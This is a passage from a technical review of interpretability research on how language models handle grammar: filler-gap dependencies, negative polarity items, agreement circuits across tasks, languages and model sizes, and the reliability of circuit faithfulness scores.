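Pythia-1B learned the common constructions first. In embedded questions, the effects of patching the residual stream were close to their final level by step 4,000, while in pseudo-clefts they were still below it at step 10,000. Kumon and Yanaka describe embedded questions as about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts, citing Boguraev and colleagues. The difference may be greater, because the counts Boguraev and colleagues published, 308 and 6, give a ratio of about 51.

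The shared heads support a common mechanism, but the model could still treat constructions differently, because one head can carry several signals along different directions of its output. This may be why the model uses the same three heads for relative clauses as for the other constructions, even though Boguraev and colleagues found that the directions for relative clauses transfer poorly.

We don't know how much of the behaviour the three heads account for. They could carry 30% of the filler's signal or 90%. To calculate a share comparable to the sufficiency of the agreement circuit, we would need the effect of patching all three heads together. Kumon and Yanaka show only the effect of each head separately, as shades of colour on a chart, and these effects may overlap.

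### DAS fails on new words

Kumon and Yanaka also compared patching with DAS on two sets of test sentences. The first set had the same vocabulary and templates as the sentences used to train the DAS directions. The second had entirely different vocabulary and a different template for each construction. Patching gave similar results on both sets, but the effects of the DAS directions in the residual stream were smaller on the second.

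When DAS directions were trained on the combined output of each attention stage, they scored lower than patching even on familiar vocabulary, especially in the early and middle layers. Someone relying on DAS alone would have concluded that later layers contribute more. Directions trained on individual heads gave results closer to those from patching, though they still lost some of their effect on the new sentences.

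This failure weakens the evidence from earlier studies that trained and tested their directions on a narrow range of sentences. A direction can fit the particular words in its training set and miss the signal that the model uses more generally. The vocabulary and template changed together, so we can't tell which change caused the failure. The conclusion that filler-gap constructions share a mechanism still holds because patching supports it independently, but the transfer percentages for particular constructions are less certain.

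### No common mechanism for "any" and "ever"

For negative polarity items, Kumon and Yanaka tested eight environments:

| Environment | Example that permits "any" | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | No patient have liked | The patient have liked |
| "Only" before a noun phrase | Only the boys have | Even the boys have |
| "Only" as an adjective | They are the only teachers that makes | They are the upset teachers that makes |
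| Quantifier | These are all of the students who showed | These are some of the students who showed |
| Superlative | This is the fastest kid that had liked | This is the fast kid that had liked |
| Conditional | The host will sleep if the guest eats | The host will sleep while the guest eats |
| Question | Has the actor sold | The actor sold |
| Embedded question | The senators wonder whether the man has found | The senators know that the man has found |

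The components that mattered varied between environments. With "no", some attention stages in earlier layers contributed, and the information reached the last word sooner. The attention and MLP stages that mattered most for conditionals differed from those that mattered most for superlatives. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the components vary because the rule depends on meaning as well as sentence structure, and the relevant meaning differs between "no", "if" and "fastest".

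This contrasts with a 2021 study by Jumelet and colleagues, who argued that a small LSTM handles all such environments with one principle, the old theory that "any" needs a context in which general statements imply specific ones. The two studies used different model designs and methods. Jumelet and colleagues examined what information the activations contain, while Kumon and Yanaka intervened on them.

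The negative result is less firm than the positive one for fillers. Kumon and Yanaka present it only for Pythia-1B, and they judge similarity from the pattern of scores without measuring it numerically. Different heads could also deliver the same signal. One could check this by training a direction on sentences with "no" and testing it on sentences with "if". Boguraev and colleagues ran this kind of test for fillers, but Kumon and Yanaka report none for negative polarity items.

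If there are separate mechanisms, a completeness figure for one environment would be weak evidence about the others. For example, the 98% figure calculated from CausalGym comes from sentences with "No", one of the eight environments.

### Strengthening the heads

To test whether the three filler-gap heads matter outside their own test sentences, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activations by a constant and measured Pythia-1B's accuracy on BLiMP. This benchmark contains 1,000 sentence pairs for each grammatical pattern, and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

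Strengthening the heads improved accuracy on filler-gap patterns or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. The improvement extended to types of gap that the original test sentences didn't include, such as missing subjects. For most patterns with room for improvement, accuracy rose steadily as the multiplier increased from 0.8 to 1.5, but one pattern had higher accuracy at 0.8 than at the normal strength of 1. The sizes of these changes appear only in charts.

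Kumon and Yanaka varied the strength of the filler-gap heads in a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and measured its accuracy on HANS, which tests whether a model can tell that one sentence follows from another without relying on superficial similarities. Accuracy rose from 51.6% with a multiplier of 0.8 to 52.3% at normal strength, 53.5% at 1.2 and 54.9% at 1.5. Guessing would score 50%, so the model remained poor at the task.

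Strengthening the three heads in Pythia-1B also improved accuracy on several other phenomena, including negative polarity items and subject-verb agreement. All of the improvement in agreement came from sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may help the model track sentence structure in general. If so, they might help explain how the model tells the subject from other nouns. The circuit built around L13 H7, the head that carries the subject's number in the same model, doesn't explain this, and L13 H7 is not one of the three. But Kumon and Yanaka don't report strengthening three other heads for comparison, so we can't rule out that strengthening almost any middle-layer heads would have helped.

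The experiment supports the claim that the heads are involved, but it doesn't measure how much the model depends on them. The lowest reported multiplier for their activations is 0.8. Multiplying by 0 would come closer to measuring this dependence, since it would remove the heads entirely and show how much of the preference remains.

### Places where a gap can't occur

A full account of filler-gap dependencies would also explain where the model doesn't allow a gap. English speakers accept "The teacher laughed because the student dropped the book" but not "What did the teacher laugh because the student dropped?" Linguists call the "because" clause an island, a part of a sentence that blocks such a dependency. A mechanism that only carried the filler forward to the next verb would wrongly predict a gap after "dropped".

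The studies above don't trace how a model applies this restriction. Desai and Nair leave that question to future work. They cite earlier tests in which models trained on child-scale data had learned the restriction only partly, with large differences between types of island.

The closest evidence is that strengthening the three heads in Pythia-1B noticeably improved accuracy on island sentences in BLiMP. The heads might help the model to apply island constraints, or they might only make it predict gaps more strongly. Some of the benchmark's pairs contrast sentences like "Who did the teacher hug after meeting the student?" and "Who did the teacher hug the student after meeting?", where the correct sentence has its gap immediately after the first verb. A stronger prediction of a gap would favour that sentence even if the heads had nothing to do with islands.

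## Does an explanation of one construction carry over to other constructions, languages and models?

The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B accounts for roughly four fifths of one grammatical choice in a few types of English sentence. Completeness also depends on coverage, the range of constructions, languages and models that an explanation applies to. A circuit could recover the whole logit difference after "The keys to the cabinet" without explaining why "No student has ever" is acceptable. If circuits don't carry over, researchers will have to trace each construction separately, and perhaps again for each language and model.

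### Running one task's circuit on another task

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks are "formal", meaning that they test whether the model gets the form of language right:

| Formal task | Input | Expected continuation |
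|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Gendered pronouns | The heroine went home because | she |
| Negative polarity items | The customer that the managers liked has | never (not "ever") |
| Plurals of invented words | First, there was one trult. Now there are two | trults |
| Word categories | Roses are a type of | flower |

The other five are "functional" tasks, in which a model uses language to reason or recall facts. They include naming a country's capital and the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied.

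The circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP stages. Hanna and colleagues estimated the effect of every connection from 500 examples per task, then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that met a preset faithfulness threshold of 85%. Agreement needed 0.71% of the model's connections on average, while a task about remembering the colours of objects needed 3.00%. The search also produced a circuit of known faithfulness for negative polarity items, which Kumon and Yanaka's patching experiments did not.

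The 85% is less demanding than it looks, because Hanna and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit with its activations on the other half of the minimal pair instead of with averages. Suppose the model's preference is +4 on the original sentence and −4 on its counterpart. A circuit with 85% faithfulness then has a preference of −4 + 0.85 × 8 = 2.8. With a baseline of zero, as in most of the agreement studies, the same result would count as 2.8 / 4 = 70%.

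Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.15 share about a quarter of their connections. Some of this overlap has little to do with grammar, because every circuit for every task included all of the model's MLP stages.

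They also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for formal tasks had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on other formal tasks. In the example above, a faithfulness of 0.11 would leave the preference at about −3.1, so the model would still strongly favour the wrong answer. A circuit that meets the 85% requirement on its own task therefore usually explains other grammatical tasks very poorly.

There was some sign that the formal tasks share a mechanism. The medians between formal and functional tasks were even lower, at 0.01 and 0.05, and the five formal tasks ended up together when Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best. The pattern was clearer in circuits made of whole heads and MLP stages, where the circuits for agreement and negative polarity items did relatively well on each other's tasks. But those circuits contained about a quarter of the model, so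 they were more likely to include whatever another task needed. In the 2026 journal version, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every task needs all of them.

### How much do two circuits for the same task differ?

An overlap of 0.15 is hard to judge without knowing how much two circuits for the same task would overlap. Nearly all the overlaps Hanna and colleagues report are well above the level for randomly chosen connections. The highest was only 0.43, between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which are almost the same task.

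*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) offers a better comparison for agreement. It describes 75 circuits from five models, found with nouns of different frequencies and with three random draws of examples for each condition. Circuits for common and rare nouns contained different connections, but so did circuits from two draws with equally common nouns, and by a similar amount. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from noise in the search. The circuits retained between 89.5% and 93.8% of accuracy on average, depending on the model. (These are shares of accuracy, so they aren't comparable with faithfulness.)

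Comparing lists of connections can therefore make two mechanisms look more different than they are. Running a circuit on another task tests more directly whether it carries over, and those scores were low too.

### Units that respond to grammatical errors

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied far more of grammar in less depth. They used all 67 paradigms, or grammatical patterns, in BLiMP, the benchmark on which Kumon and Yanaka tested their filler-gap heads. For each paradigm, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they took the following steps:

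1. Record every number in the residual stream after each layer, at the last token of each sentence. They call each of these numbers a unit.
2. Ignoring the sign, use a t-test to compare each unit's activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.
3. Select the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics.
4. Set these units to zero and measure how often the model still gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, using pairs that played no part in the selection.

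The selection is reliable, since the units selected using one half of a paradigm shared 63% to 95% of their members with those selected using the other half, depending on the paradigm, compared with 1% by chance. Removing the units has less impressive effects. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
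| 1% of units set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% of units set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1% of units set to an average value | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Guessing would score 50%, so a model that started at 85% would lose 35 points if the ablation destroyed its ability. Removing the selected 1% of units lowers accuracy by much less than that, and in the last two rows it lowers accuracy only slightly more than removing random units does. These are averages, and the drop varies widely between models. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the selected 1% to zero, accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek and 3.9 to 5.5 in the other four models.

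Hanna and colleagues had criticised an earlier study that selected units in a similar way. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so comparing activations is likely to select them, and disturbing them harms almost everything the model does. Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked for this problem by randomly dividing grammatical sentences into two fake categories and repeating the selection. The units selected using different halves of the data then overlapped by only about 1%, so the method doesn't simply select the same high-activation units every time. The check doesn't show that zeroing the selected units harms grammar in particular.

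### Agreement forms a group, but most of grammar doesn't

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the units for different paradigms. BLiMP's paradigms fall into 12 categories, six of which appear below. The figure expected by chance is again about 1%.

| Category | Shared with paradigms in the same category | Shared with paradigms in other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement ("these books") | 69% | 10% |
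| Subject-verb agreement | 40% | 9% |
| Anaphor agreement ("she saw herself") | 23% | 8% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 13% | 5% |
| Negative polarity items | 7% | 3% |
| Islands | 5% | 2% |

The low figure for negative polarity items fits with Kumon and Yanaka's finding that different components matter after "no", "if" and "fastest". The units selected for the three kinds of agreement also overlap by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and the rest of grammar. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 paradigms. An explanation of one kind of agreement might therefore help explain another, but we shouldn't expect it to help much with islands.

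A control experiment by Kryvosheieva and colleagues suggests that some of the units shared by different kinds of agreement may simply respond to an unexpected word. They replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the sentence's meaning without breaking a grammatical rule. The units that responded to these swaps had a 13% overlap with the agreement units. This is nearly as high as the overlap between different kinds of agreement, and higher than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar.

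The units also have a different role from the components of a circuit. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected them by their activations at the end of a complete sentence, after any error has occurred, whereas an agreement circuit has to make the right verb more likely before it appears. Two constructions could share units that respond to errors and still use separate mechanisms to choose the next word.

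### How many of the 67 paradigms have a circuit?

BLiMP also gives a rough measure of the share of English grammar that circuit studies have covered. The estimate below matches BLiMP's paradigms to the test sentences used for circuits with a stated faithfulness. These circuits come from Marks and colleagues, Arora, Wu and colleagues, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, Hanna and colleagues, and Tigges and colleagues. The total depends on how close a match has to be to count.

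| What counts as a match | Paradigms added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The same rule in the same kind of sentence | Subject-verb agreement with regular nouns (2), with another noun in between (1), and across a relative clause (1) | 4 (6%) |
| The same rule with irregular nouns such as "women" | Subject-verb agreement with irregular nouns (2) | 6 (9%) |
| A closely related rule | Gender of reflexive pronouns (1), "ever" with "not" or with nothing to permit it (3), basic determiner-noun agreement (2) | 12 (18%) |

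Six is the most reasonable estimate, because all the paradigms in the last row differ from the sentences used to find a circuit. For example, the pronoun circuits are for predicting "he" or "she", while BLiMP tests "himself" and "herself". Even on the most generous count, none of the seven filler-gap paradigms or eight island paradigms has a circuit with a faithfulness figure. Including Yao and colleagues' circuit would not change the total, since it also concerns subject-verb agreement.

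The count could be too low, because other published circuits might cover more paradigms. It also treats all paradigms as equally distinct, although eight of them concern determiner-noun agreement, and two of those share 86% of their units in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study. A matching circuit might also score worse on BLiMP's own sentences, which have more varied vocabulary than most of the templates.

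### From English to other languages

Agreement is also the best-studied case across languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested whether the main agreement head in Gemma 2B carries the same signal in English and Spanish. The direction along which the head's output varied most across English examples separated singular from plural subjects. Adding this direction to the head's output in Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the model prefer plural verbs, and subtracting it in sentences with plural subjects had the opposite effect. The model's other top predictions hardly changed.

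This is good evidence of a shared signal, but it doesn't show how much of Spanish agreement the English circuit explains. Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose how strongly to push along the direction, and a strong enough push can reverse the model's choice of verb form even if the direction normally carries only part of the signal. The final stage also differs somewhat, as the last MLP layer contributes more in Spanish than in English, partly through neurons that respond specifically to languages other than English. In Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, the English direction reversed the choice of Spanish verb form after plural subjects but only weakened the preference for the correct form after singular ones.

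Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. Their prompts have the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. They applied the sufficiency calculation to every attention head separately, replacing its output with the output it gave on a prompt with a different pronoun and measuring how far this moved the model towards the verb form for that pronoun.

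They then checked whether the same heads had large effects in different languages. For languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59, and it ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the pronouns. A correlation of 1 would mean that the heads' effects had the same relative sizes in both languages, ignoring their sign. Using a broader measure that doesn't require two different verb forms, they found much less similarity with Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, where the verb stays the same. English resembled the first group more closely when the subject called for a form like "speaks". The heads' effects seem to depend more on whether the model has to choose a visible verb ending than on the language of the text.

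The heads that two languages share also attend to similar parts of the prompt, with an average similarity of 0.93. This figure is less informative than it seems, because Gidi and colleagues divided the prompt into only three parts (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and the last received more than two thirds of the attention.

Gidi and colleagues' prompts make agreement unusually easy because the pronoun is the only possible subject. The model doesn't have to choose between two nouns, as it does in "The keys to the cabinet". They also kept only examples that the model answered correctly, examined attention heads but not MLPs, and never tested the heads together as a circuit. We know that similar heads matter in many languages, but not how much of agreement they account for in any of them.

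Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own method in Gemma 3 4B. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of their units for subject-verb number agreement, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Across 57 languages, the overlap tended to be greater between languages with more similar syntax (rank correlation 0.46). An English circuit is therefore a better guide to some languages than to others, and researchers would have to measure how good a guide it is in each case.

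### From small models to large ones

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at each of the 154 saved training checkpoints. Their four tasks included subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns. They kept the smallest circuit they could find that retained at least 80% of the model's performance.

By the end of training, all but the smallest model performed these tasks about equally well, but larger models tended to have larger circuits. So two models can perform alike on a grammatical test even though the explanation for one is longer. Tigges and colleagues were still optimistic that circuits found in small models could help researchers understand larger ones, because the general algorithm for name completion looked similar across sizes.

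Later results support that optimism only for broad descriptions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found one dominant agreement head in each of three Gemma models, including one with 7 billion parameters, though in a different position each time. But even versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in random seed need very different numbers of neurons for agreement. With only one model of each size, a difference between sizes could therefore be partly due to chance. Gidi and colleagues found no simple relationship between a model's size and how similar its agreement heads are across languages, so we can't extrapolate that similarity to larger models either.

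Much less is known about how models with more than about 12 billion parameters handle grammar. Tigges and colleagues measured how well Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B performed the tasks, but didn't search them for circuits because of the computation required. Hanna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, were the largest that circuit-finding methods could then handle. Kumon and Yanaka studied models with up to 12 billion parameters by patching one component at a time, but this doesn't measure the faithfulness of a whole circuit.

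Some work of this kind is feasible on larger models despite the computation it requires. Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. For the grammatical behaviours discussed here, though, every faithfulness figure comes from a model with at most 9 billion parameters. Applying those figures to a much larger model assumes that its mechanisms are similar, which none of these studies has tested.

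## How far can the figures be trusted?

A study's score depends on how the researchers ran the test, even for the models and sentences it covered. The same search can also find a different circuit when run on a new sample of sentences, and several incompatible explanations can pass the same test.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues identified six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit, such as which values should replace the original activations. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

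To see how much this matters, they retested the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had reported to be 87% faithful.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut the connections outside the circuit, instead of ablating the components outside it | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt as replacements, instead of averages | Lower, but statistically significant only when ablating components |
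| Treat all word positions alike, instead of following the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the average activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those, instead of dividing one average by another | Substantially higher |

Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it, while cutting a connection changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues proposed specific connections but tested whole components, so other connections between members of the circuit stayed active during the test. The test that best matches their original hypothesis cuts every connection outside the circuit and keeps word positions separate. When Miller and colleagues ran it, the median score was well over 100%.

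We can't correct for these choices with a fixed conversion. Keeping word positions separate raised the score of the name-completion circuit but lowered the score of a circuit that completes Python function documentation.

The replacement values matter because they determine what the model can still do without the circuit. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B concerns whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with averages, it chose the correct sport about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model was never correct, and neither was the circuit. The researchers who found this circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so a score of zero doesn't refute their finding, but it shows that replacement activations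 can push a model towards the wrong answer. The circuits that Hanna and colleagues found for ten tasks also had to counteract replacement activations that favoured wrong answers.

Miller and colleagues tested zero ablation only on tiny transformers whose algorithms are known in advance. One of them calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". An attention head in this model uses the position of each character, which it receives through one connection. Positions are the same in every input, so patching the connection from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys the information. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind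 of replacement as the search.

An agreement circuit should include neurons that mark the second word of every sentence as the subject if the researchers want to explain how the model finds the subject, but not if they want to explain only how the model uses the subject's number.

Scores also vary between prompts. In the name-completion task, the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores can come from a small error, because the circuit's logit difference is divided by the model's, which may be close to zero. For example, if the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.5 and 0.5, the circuit is off by about the same amount both times but scores 88% on the first prompt and 500% on the second. The average of these percentages is 294%, whereas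 dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's gives 98%.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this kind of variation is largely benign, because the worst scores tend to occur where the model's own behaviour is weak. This explains the outliers well, but probably not all of the spread among typical prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples.

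### Keeping word positions apart

Many automatic searches keep or discard a connection based on the sum of its estimated effects at all word positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this can cause.

- **Cancellation.** If a connection adds 3 to the logit difference at one word and subtracts 3 at another, its total is 0. The search drops it even though it matters in both places.
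- **Overestimation.** A connection that contributes 0.5 at each of five words has a total of 2.5. It outranks a connection that contributes 2 at the only word where it has any effect.

On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, allowing effects to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1% of the ranking, compared with 3.9% when a different subset of the prompts was used. For overestimation, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

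Haklay and colleagues then searched for circuits that could include a connection at some positions and leave it out at others. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a year so that it is later than one already mentioned, these circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Part of this reduction comes from the way connections are counted, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each of its connections at every position.

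The agreement circuits from Marks and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues already treat positions separately. This is easy with template sentences, where the subject is always in the same place. For sentences of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues used a language model to divide each sentence into labelled parts and treated each part as one position. When the labelling model put all four digits of a year into one part instead of splitting them into two pairs, small circuits became less faithful and larger ones more faithful. Researchers studying agreement in ordinary text will have to make similar decisions, which will affect their faithfulness scores.

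### Does a new sample give the same circuit?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits for agreement can differ when researchers draw new examples from the same source. Some of this variation comes from how a circuit search estimates effects. The integrated gradients method multiplies an average gradient by the total change in a component's activation between the two halves of a minimal pair, but Wu and colleagues point out that the activation may not change evenly.

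For example, suppose the input changes from one half to the other in two steps. A component's activation stays at 0 during the first step, when its gradient is 4, and rises to 1 during the second, when its gradient is 0. The component changes only when this has no effect on the output, but integrated gradients still give it a score of 1 × (4 + 0) / 2 = 2. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change during that step, which gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

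They compared the two methods on agreement and two other tasks, in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task they took four samples of 1,000 sentences from a pool of about 10,000, ran a separate circuit search on each, and measured how much the circuits overlapped. The circuits from their own method overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

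Better estimates of each connection's importance can't remove all of the variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every connection in GPT-2 small separately on the name-completion task, so their scores involved no approximation. A connection's importance still varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. A search averages these scores and keeps the connections above a cutoff, so small differences can produce different circuits. If the cutoff is 0.100 and two connections have average scores of 0.101 and 0.099, a few new sentences may be enough to reverse which one is kept.

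Méloux and colleagues also studied agreement, using pairs that differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, and included a Llama model with one billion parameters. They report that circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change they tried. They recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing many new datasets (they used 100) of the same size from the original, with repetition allowed, and running the entire search on each. Researchers could then report how much the circuits overlap and how much their scores vary, instead of presenting only one circuit.

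The circuit found also depends on the kind of sentence used. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement sentences from several templates and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially but shared almost no connections with circuits from the other group. They conclude that averaging over templates may not reveal a single mechanism for agreement, because the model may not have one. They also doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers the whole task, since a sentence can be phrased in countless ways. Training models to use fewer connections, which might have forced one circuit to serve all templates, didn't clearly help.

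This seems to conflict with the results for Pythia-1B, where activations from one sentence structure could usually switch the verb in another. The two studies used different models and compared different things. Wu and colleagues compared lists of connections, and a model could send the same signal along different connections in different sentences. We can't tell how different the two mechanisms are without running each group's circuit on the other group's sentences.

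### Two heads that can do the same job

Redundancy creates a problem that better sampling can't solve. Take again two interchangeable heads, A and B, that carry the plural signal from "keys" to "cabinet". Suppose the logit difference is 4 if either head works and 0 if neither does.

Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so each has a necessity of 0%, and a search that tests one head at a time discards both. But if we ablate both heads and then restore head A, the logit difference rises from 0 to 4. A circuit containing only head A therefore has a faithfulness of 100%.

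Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. They contrast it with an AND gate, in which the model needs both heads, and an ADDER gate, in which each head makes its own contribution. The table gives the logit difference in each case.

| Heads left working | OR: either is enough | AND: both needed | ADDER: contributions add up |
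|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one head from the intact model has an effect only in the AND and ADDER gates, while restoring one head when both are ablated has an effect only in the OR and ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues therefore search in both directions. They classify a connection as AND if only removal finds it, as OR if only restoration finds it, and as ADDER if both do. The final circuit contains all three kinds, and the search takes at most about twice as long.

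They checked the classification on the name-completion task by removing one or two connections from gates in GPT-2 small. The table shows how strongly the gates affected the model's output, measured as a change in KL divergence.

| Connections left working | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

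These values closely follow the theoretical pattern. Chen and colleagues also compared the gates with the functions Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. Connections into an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while connections into an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions.

Searching in both directions made circuits more complete. Chen and colleagues used a gradient method to find circuits of 5,000 connections, then removed each circuit from the model. The model still chose the correct name 29% of the time without the circuit from a one-way search, but only 9% of the time without the circuit from a two-way search. With 1,000 connections, the figures were 39% and 26%. Two slower search methods improved less at 1,000 connections, from 40% to 33% and from 32% to 26%, because even a one-way search with these methods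 usually finds one member of an OR gate. A gradient method can miss both members because it estimates the effect of each connection while all the others are working.

Most automatic searches for agreement circuits use gradients in this way. Chen and colleagues tested reflexive pronouns, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", but not subject-verb agreement. The two-way circuits were more complete for reflexive pronouns as well. Their method puts many ADDER connections in the wrong category unless the two searches return about the same number of connections, and it can't identify more complicated arrangements, such as a gate that is active only when exactly one of its inputs is.

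Averaging out L13 H7, the main head in Pythia-1B's agreement circuit, removes 67% of the agreement gap. This high necessity is reassuring, because it couldn't happen if another head were a full substitute. A low necessity score is harder to interpret, since the component may be irrelevant or may have a backup.

Minimal pairs offer a simple way to look for backups. If the model represents a singular subject by the absence of a plural signal, copying head A's activation from "The key" into "The keys" removes A's plural signal, and copying from "The keys" into "The key" adds it. In the OR gate, the first patch has 0% of the full effect and the second has 100%. In the AND gate, the first has 100% and the second has 0%. In the ADDER gate, both have 50%. A score that averages the two directions would be 50% for all three gates, so researchers would need to report each direction separately to distinguish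 the gates.

### How many explanations can fit?

It is harder to tell whether only one explanation can pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One of them, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

Researchers tried every way of removing neurons and connections from a network, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer for every input. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, they found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with its activations, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two algorithms and looked for each in the network. This didn't single out one explanation either, because both algorithms matched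 perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow them to one.

These numbers overstate the difficulty for a study of agreement, because Méloux and colleagues require only that a circuit gives the right answers. They don't require the rest of the network to fail without it, as a completeness score does, or the circuit to match the strength of the model's preference. Networks that they trained on several tasks at once also had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four tasks. A language model might have fewer too, because it has to do many things with the same components. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large models, but argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears with size should explain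 why.

In Pythia-1B, the evidence about where the mechanism is seems stronger than the evidence about what it computes. A circuit without L13 H7 would have difficulty accounting for most of the agreement gap, so many alternative circuits are unlikely. But this head may not be carrying the number of the subject. In "The guard near the doctors", it could be carrying the number of the first noun. The circuit still works when a phrase such as "At the office" comes first, which is evidence against that rule, but the head could be carrying the number of the first noun that doesn't follow a preposition. Testing "The guard's doctors" would distinguish this rule from the correct one. Testing the circuit on more sentences of the original kind would raise our confidence in its score without ruling out this interpretation.

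Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control a model, two explanations that both allow this may be equally acceptable. That is reasonable for some purposes, but it doesn't help when the explanations predict different behaviour on sentences nobody has tested.

A related difficulty arises when researchers look for an algorithm inside a network. They need a map that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such as "the subject is plural". They test the map by using it to change a variable and checking whether the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, it can compute variables that the network itself does not. For example, it could take activations that only identify the noun as "keys" or "cabinet" and work out from these whether the subject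 is plural.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) concludes that the test is meaningless without limits on the map. With sufficiently flexible maps, the predicted output occurred over 80% of the time even in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Restricting the map to linear functions, as DAS does by looking for a single direction, avoids this problem, but a linear map will miss any information the model stores non-linearly. Training still affects the test results, since simpler maps become sufficient for a perfect score as a model learns.

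### A direction the model doesn't use

A linear map can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that patching a direction can activate a normally dormant pathway. A small example shows how this can happen with the patching formula that DAS uses.

Suppose an activation at "cabinet" consists of two numbers. The first is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, but no later component uses it. The second is always 0, but if it changed, later components would add four times its value to the preference for "are". The activation is therefore (1, 0) for "The keys to the cabinet" and (−1, 0) for "The key to the cabinet".

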